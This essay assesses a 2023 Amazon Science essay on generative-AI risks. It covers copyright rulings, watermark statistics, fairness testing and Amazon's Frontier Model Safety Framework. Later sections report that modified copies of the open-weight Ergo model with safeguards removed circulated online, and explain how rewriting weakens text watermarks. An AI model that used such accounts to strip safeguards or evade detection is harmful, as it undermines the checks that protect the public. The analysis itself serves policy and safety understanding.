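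A filter that suppresses images of Spiderman has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information that the developer removed from the model. The filter will also block some parodies, which may be legal. If the developer removes the information but adds no filter, a user can supply it again in the prompt.

Achille and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2023. They wrote that a disgorged model may still produce output similar to the removed data, and that this is not a bug, since some sentences are the likely answer to a prompt whether or not the model saw them in training. That is a fair reply if the complaint is about consent, and Bogen and colleagues agree that retraining without someone's data might satisfy a deletion request made on those grounds. But it doesn't help Disney, which objects to the pictures themselves. Disgorgement is therefore useful in fewer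 cases than the essay suggests. The technical work is also unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both disgorgement and unlearning among its open problems.

### What courts had decided by late 2026

Kearns expected a combination of technology, policy and law to settle the intellectual-property questions. Courts have started to address them, but they disagree about which act of copying matters.

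Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work. The main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, especially for a new purpose. Two federal district judges in Northern California ruled on it in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both decisions depended on the facts before the court, and the *Bartz* judge considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, describes the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz* as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. This reading is loose because a settlement sets no precedent and the pirated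 library was a separate issue from training.

In the first ruling by a federal appeals court, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries from its competitor Thomson Reuters (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Mills takes the ruling to exclude fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The ruling's effect on LLMs is therefore still uncertain.

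In 2026, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated songs memorised in the model as copies, because users could get them back out, and compared the model to a compressed MP3 file. A British court had taken the opposite view in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. On the Munich court's reasoning, the infringing copy is inside the model, so disgorgement would address it directly, but even a perfect output filter would not be enough.

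A case before the EU's highest court focuses more on outputs. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over news articles that the Gemini chatbot retrieved and used in its answers. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026; summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He thinks an EU exception for text and data mining generally permits training, but not on plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). In his view, an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original, but not if it merely reports the same facts. The provider would be liable if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and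 effective measures against it. A good similarity filter might count as such a measure.

His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. Even if the judges follow it, the skateboarding cat would probably be safe from this kind of claim, because the opinion would protect a publication's specific form of expression and not what it reports.

### Red and green words

Kearns also worries about cheating, where it matters whether a person wrote the text at all. His preferred solution is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in generated content that shows a model produced it. At each step, the software secretly divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list, each with about half the probability, and the model draws only from the green list. A person who doesn't know the lists will choose a green word about half the time, so the chance of writing ten green words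 in a row is about (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Kearns calls all-green text "a virtual proof" of machine authorship, but ten words are too few for that. If a university checked 10,000 ten-word sentences that students had written themselves, about ten would be all green. For a 20-word sentence, the chance of being all green falls to about one in a million.

A bigger problem is that some words have no good substitute. After "Barack", nearly all of the probability may belong to "Obama", so the lists can't split it evenly, and if "Obama" is red the model has to write something wrong. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a softer version that favours green words without banning red ones. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green word, which multiplies that word's odds against any red word by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. Where the two lists start out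 equally likely, the model then picks green about 88% of the time. But a red word that started with a probability of 99% still has 93%, so the model usually still writes "Obama".

The detector then counts the green words and measures how far the total is from chance. For G green words out of T, with lists of equal size:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 100-word text with 70 green words is four standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance, since z = (70 − 50)/5 = 4. A person would use at least 70 green words by chance in about one in 25,000 texts of that length.

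Counting also makes the test much harder to defeat, although rewriting every sentence would still remove the pattern. Suppose a model writes 100 words, all green, and a student replaces 30 of them, no two adjacent. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, each word determines the lists for the next one, so each replacement affects two words, and 60 words now have an even chance of being green. About 30 of those will be green, which with the 40 undisturbed words again makes 70. Kearns's all-green rule would almost certainly miss this text, but the count would still give strong evidence.

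Some developers, including Google, now watermark text from their models. Reuel and colleagues note that the idea is popular with policymakers, but say it is unclear whether current methods can achieve what policymakers want or will hold up as AI improves. As Kearns says, developers also have to provide the proof themselves, so a watermark identifies only the output of companies that cooperate. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, without a watermark, so the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A student who asks a chatbot to correct an essay's grammar may get a watermarked essay back, so a watermark doesn't prove cheating either.

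### Can detectors win?

The alternative is to train a model to tell human text from machine text without the developer's help. Kearns doubts that this will work in the long run, because generative models are built to produce what a person might plausibly have written, and every improvement makes their text harder to detect.

Basic statistics supports him. Let d be the distance between the distributions of human and machine text, where 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they do not overlap. For any detector,

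share of machine texts caught − share of human texts wrongly flagged ≤ d

If d is 0.1 and a university tolerates false accusations against 1% of honest students, its detector can catch at most 11% of the machine-written texts. Small differences add up over many sentences, so d is larger for a long essay than for a paragraph, and detectors may keep working on long documents after they fail on short ones. But developers who train a model to write more like people reduce d for texts of every length.

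A watermark adds a difference to a model's text that only someone with the key can measure, so it can work even when the prose is otherwise indistinguishable from a person's. But a student who wants to cheat can choose a model without a watermark.

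## Specialised uses and Amazon's later safety policy

The last main remedy Kearns discusses is specialised use. He writes that in 2023 people treated generative AI as an open-ended playground and had only vague expectations of it. He expected more focused uses to follow soon, and thought this specialisation might be "the greatest defense", because people who know what they want from a model can more easily decide what it should and shouldn't produce.

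### The simulated focus group

Kearns gives a virtual focus group as an example of a specialised use. A marketer writes prompts that describe imaginary consumers by age, gender, occupation and location, and asks an LLM which of two products each would prefer. The marketer can remove any even remotely toxic output without worrying much about censorship, because the answers don't need to include slurs. The marketer may also want to keep correlations between gender and taste that a fairness rule would remove in other uses, because they are valuable information.

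Unlike the Dr. Hanson prompt, this use also has a target, which is the preferences of real consumers. Suppose that 60% of real women and 40% of real men prefer the first product. A simulation that gives 50% for both is useless to the marketer, and one that gives 90% and 10% exaggerates a modest difference into a stereotype. The marketer can find either error by surveying real consumers.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs can imitate people this well. In his 2025 Amazon Science essay *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*, Kearns discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested second player would accept a penny. Real people usually offer between $3 and $5, and they often reject much lower offers. Kearns mentions an early experiment in which LLMs reproduced this behaviour almost exactly.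 But the game is so famous that its results were probably in the models' training data, which can't include how retired people in Florida feel about a product that doesn't exist yet.

The focus group is also an easy case because the marketer's goal harms hardly anyone. If the products were loans or job openings, the same correlations could lead a company to advertise the better ones mainly to men. A specific goal makes decisions easier for whoever holds it, but other people may object to the goal, and Kearns doesn't discuss that conflict.

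### Who tests the application?

For high-risk uses, Kearns recommends testing the model for fairness in the application at hand. A lender that uses an LLM to predict repayment, for example, can compare false-rejection rates as it would for any lending model.

This is good advice, but following it takes a lot of data. Suppose the true rates are 8% for men and 12% for women. With 200 creditworthy applicants of each gender, the standard error of the gap is about three percentage points, so a measured gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Estimating the gap to within one point would take about 7,000 of each. A large bank has that many records, but a small lender may not.

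The company that built the model can't do this testing for everyone. Kearns and Aaron Roth explain why in *Responsible AI in the wild* (Amazon Science, later in 2023), about their work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS sells speech transcription to organisations that build it into their own systems. A hospital might use it to transcribe doctors' spoken notes, and one floor might have new imaging equipment that makes a regular noise at an unusual frequency. If AWS's recordings contained nothing similar, the service will probably make more errors on that floor, and the increase may be larger for some accents than others.

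This example complicates the specialisation argument, because transcription is already a specialised task and many conditions can still vary. It does support Kearns's advice about testing, since the hospital can test the service on recordings made on that floor. Kearns and Roth also recommend that customers do this kind of testing, but they say that many customers buy these services because they lack the resources or expertise to build their own. Such customers may struggle to test them too.

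Kearns and Roth's account of how AWS measures fairness is better evidence for specialisation. Speech recordings usually have no labels for race or gender, so AWS can't simply compare groups as a lender does. Its staff instead collect speech from people with many different accents, avoiding professional actors because their diction isn't typical, and transcribe every word by hand. They then compare the service's word error rate across accents:

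word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

At a word error rate of 5%, a doctor's 200-word note contains about ten errors, and at 10%, about 20. This measure reflects what speakers care about, and testers don't have to guess anyone's race from a voice. AWS also checks some recordings against what speakers report about their own race and gender. The measure works because transcription has a correct answer, unlike writing a story about Dr. Hanson.

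### Assistants that need unstated rules

By 2025 Kearns was writing about AI agents, LLM-based systems that act for a user through apps, online accounts and payment services. His ideal agent is a general personal assistant. It books and pays for a trip without asking its user about obvious decisions, but checks when there is real doubt, such as whether to charge theatre tickets on a business trip to the personal or the work credit card.

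Such an agent needs rules that its user has never put into words. Kearns gives his own habits with doors as an example. He locks his house when he leaves, unless he is only stepping outside to water the plants. He keeps his office door open when he is happy to talk and closes it without locking it when he needs to concentrate. He sometimes leaves it open with valuables inside while he is away, because he trusts the people on his floor and will be nearby. People have similar habits with passwords, which they may share for Netflix but not for a bank account. Kearns argues that one person's behaviour provides too little data for an agent to learn such rules from scratch. Good formal languages exist for writing the rules down, but people have trouble stating them.

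AI agents that act as personal assistants are quite unlike the future Kearns predicted in 2023. A developer can know the goal of a simulated focus group in advance, but a personal assistant must serve whatever goals its user has. Each task may be specific, like booking a flight, yet nobody will have tested the agent on that task for that user.

Information about the user could provide some of the benefits of specialisation, though. An assistant told whether its user is writing a realistic novel or a careers leaflet has a better basis for choosing Dr. Hanson's pronoun than a model given only half a sentence. But this reduces the user's privacy, and Kearns worries about how much an agent will pass on to other companies' agents. For example, a traveller's agent needs to tell an airline's agent when the traveller would pay for an upgrade, but should not reveal the traveller's savings.

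By late 2026, specialisation was only partial. Companies sell many tools for particular jobs such as coding and legal research, but they often build them on general models, and general assistants remain very popular. Even models with a stated speciality can do a wide range of work. Amazon (2026) presents Ergo, its newest model, as a tool for software engineering and agents, but the company's examples of what it can do include checking documents for legal teams and sorting a weekend's customer email.

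Specialisation also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Testing a model for its intended use protects people when users stick to that use, but someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore what the product is for.

### How far Kearns speaks for Amazon

Kearns signed the 2023 essay and wrote most of it in the first person, as a survey of concerns and possible remedies. He speaks for the company in one sentence, where he writes "At Amazon, our hope is" that a balance of technical, social, legal and policy measures can reduce the risks and keep much of the technology's usefulness. He makes no commitments on Amazon's behalf, so the company's later conduct shouldn't be judged by whether it followed the essay. The essay is more useful as evidence of which risks a researcher working with Amazon thought worth discussing in early 2023.

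Amazon's service cards are closer to company policy. Each describes what a particular AI service is for and how Amazon tested it. Kearns and Roth, for example, refer readers to the transcription service's card to see how AWS checks fairness by race and gender. Because a card covers one product, customers can compare it with their own results.

Amazon also organises its responsible-AI work around eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Amazon Science describes training the Nova models to behave well on all of these except explainability, governance and transparency. Most of Kearns's concerns fit under one of the eight, with toxicity under safety and hallucination under veracity, but copyright, cheating and the disruption of work have no dimension of their own.

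In July 2023, within months of the essay, Amazon and six other companies voluntarily committed at the White House to internal and external testing before release, including for biological and cyber risks. Kearns had mentioned neither risk. Kearns and Roth cite these commitments in support of letting outsiders examine AI systems, but their own examples are mainly about finding bias. That October, Amazon also published a statement on its model evaluations, security measures and vulnerability reporting, according to AGORA's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies.

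### The 2025 framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, in connection with the Paris AI summit. It applies to Amazon's most capable models and sets three Critical Capability Thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which Amazon may not deploy a model without adequate safeguards. A model crosses a threshold if it can do one of the following:

- guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
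- enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber operations, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them
- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks

A model reaches the weapons or cyber threshold only if it provides "material uplift", meaning substantial help beyond what people can get from public research or existing tools such as internet search. Testers can measure uplift by comparing a group that has access to the model with one that doesn't. If 10 of 100 people complete a task without the model and 16 of 100 do so with it, the uplift is six percentage points.

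Amazon doesn't say how much uplift is material, or how often a non-expert must succeed for the result to be reliable. Kearns suggests a possible tolerance of one percentage point for a lending model, but the framework gives no comparable figure for weapons. The threshold for AI research is very high, because a model that did nine tenths of the work would not be "fully automating" it.

Amazon promises to test frontier models during training, before release and before any major update. Testers first try to find the limits of a model's capabilities. If those capabilities cross a threshold, the testers report this to senior leaders, who must approve the planned safeguards. The safeguards are then tested, and if they don't work, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added effective ones.

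Amazon makes all of these decisions itself. The ban also covers deployment but not development, which suits weapons and cyberattacks better than automated AI research. A company could use a model to automate its research internally without releasing it.

| | Kearns's essay | Amazon's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Bias, privacy leaks, offensive or false output, copying, cheating and disruption of work | Weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
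| Trigger | For fairness tests, a high-risk application such as lending | A dangerous level of ability, whatever the model is for |
| Obligation | None | No deployment without adequate safeguards |

The most important difference is that Kearns wants developers to test what a model will do in its intended use, while Amazon's later policy tests the most it can do, whoever uses it. Fairness depends on the use, so it has to be tested in the intended one. Testing for misuse has to cover the limits of what the model can do, because attackers choose how to use it.

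Amazon writes that the framework "complements" its broader responsible-AI work, and two of Kearns's remedies reappear in it. Amazon reviews training data to find and remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and it filters prompts and outputs. Data review may work better for weapons than for offensive language. Kearns warned that developers must be sure no context would ever call for what they remove. Almost no context calls for instructions for a nerve agent, although ordinary textbooks contain much of the underlying chemistry. Amazon has a lot to review because, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, it trains Nova on licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data.

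The two kinds of work also overlap in practice. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon describes red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find faults in its fairness, privacy and veracity. It also hires specialists to test whether models will help with weapons.

### Two Nova verdicts and no visible revision

In 2025 Amazon evaluated Nova Premier under the framework and concluded that it was safe to release. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reached the same conclusion about Nova 2 Lite, which they judged to be below all three thresholds. They report that external reviewers agreed, though the independent auditors they name covered weapons and automated research but not cyber operations.

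Outside testers found that Nova 2 Lite gave people meaningful help in planning radiological attacks, though not enough to cross the overall weapons threshold. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which the framework did not strictly require.

Krishna and colleagues are less careful with the cyber threshold. At one point they describe it as enabling "a non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but the framework's threshold refers to a moderately skilled person. A non-expert needs more help, so their version would be harder for a model to reach. They refer to moderately skilled people in their conclusion, so this may be a slip.

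They also treat their results as a guide to Nova Act, Amazon's agent product, which runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. That is a reasonable first guess, but customisation and access to tools can make an agent more capable than its base model. Kearns's advice to test the application itself would also be useful here.

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it only "as necessary". No revised version appears to be public as of early December 2026, almost 22 months after publication, and Krishna and colleagues applied the same three thresholds in January. The lack of an update doesn't break the promise, but outsiders can't tell whether the annual reviews took place.

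Amazon's public position has stayed close to its framework. In September, a spokesperson said that AI developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Matt Garman, who runs AWS, has since argued that safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, *Get the foundation right*, 2026). The framework does include something like one, a promise not to deploy a model whose safeguards fail.

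### Ergo, without the filters

Amazon released Ergo as an open-weight model on 1 December 2026, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without Amazon's hosted filters. The framework fits such a release poorly because its security measures are meant to stop outsiders from obtaining a model's parameters or removing its guardrails, and Ergo's parameters are now public. That leaves only the safeguards Amazon can build into a model through data review and training, including training to resist malicious changes.

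The safeguards may not last long. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported one day after the release that altered versions that bypass them were already circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Amazon's licence forbids this but is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for casual users, because the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type. An organisation that can rent a server that powerful can still run it.

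Ergo's abilities without any safeguards therefore matter more than those of the Nova models did. It is unclear whether Amazon evaluated these abilities under the framework. The benchmark results in Amazon's announcement cover coding, science and professional work, and KIberblick's detailed account of the release mentions no test for dangerous abilities. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier" model, so by its own rules it should have tested Ergo against all three thresholds before the release and published information about the evaluation in connection with the launch.

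The Nova verdicts can't replace that evaluation. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Software skill helps in finding vulnerabilities, so the cyber threshold is the most pressing of the three. Fully automated research seems much further off, since Ergo scored only 20.5% on Amazon's longest tasks, compared with 72.6% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

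One reason to think Ergo is below the cyber threshold is that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was already available and beats it on several public coding benchmarks. If Kimi counts as an existing tool, Ergo may provide little uplift beyond it. The framework doesn't specify whether rival models count. If they do, each company's release of a dangerous model would make it easier for the next company to justify its own.

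For more ordinary risks, Amazon's licence for Ergo follows Kearns's 2023 advice to test a model before using it in lending. According to KIberblick, Amazon did not design or test Ergo for uses that EU law classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. The customer has to do the testing, however, and Amazon has no direct way to check a model that runs on someone else's servers.
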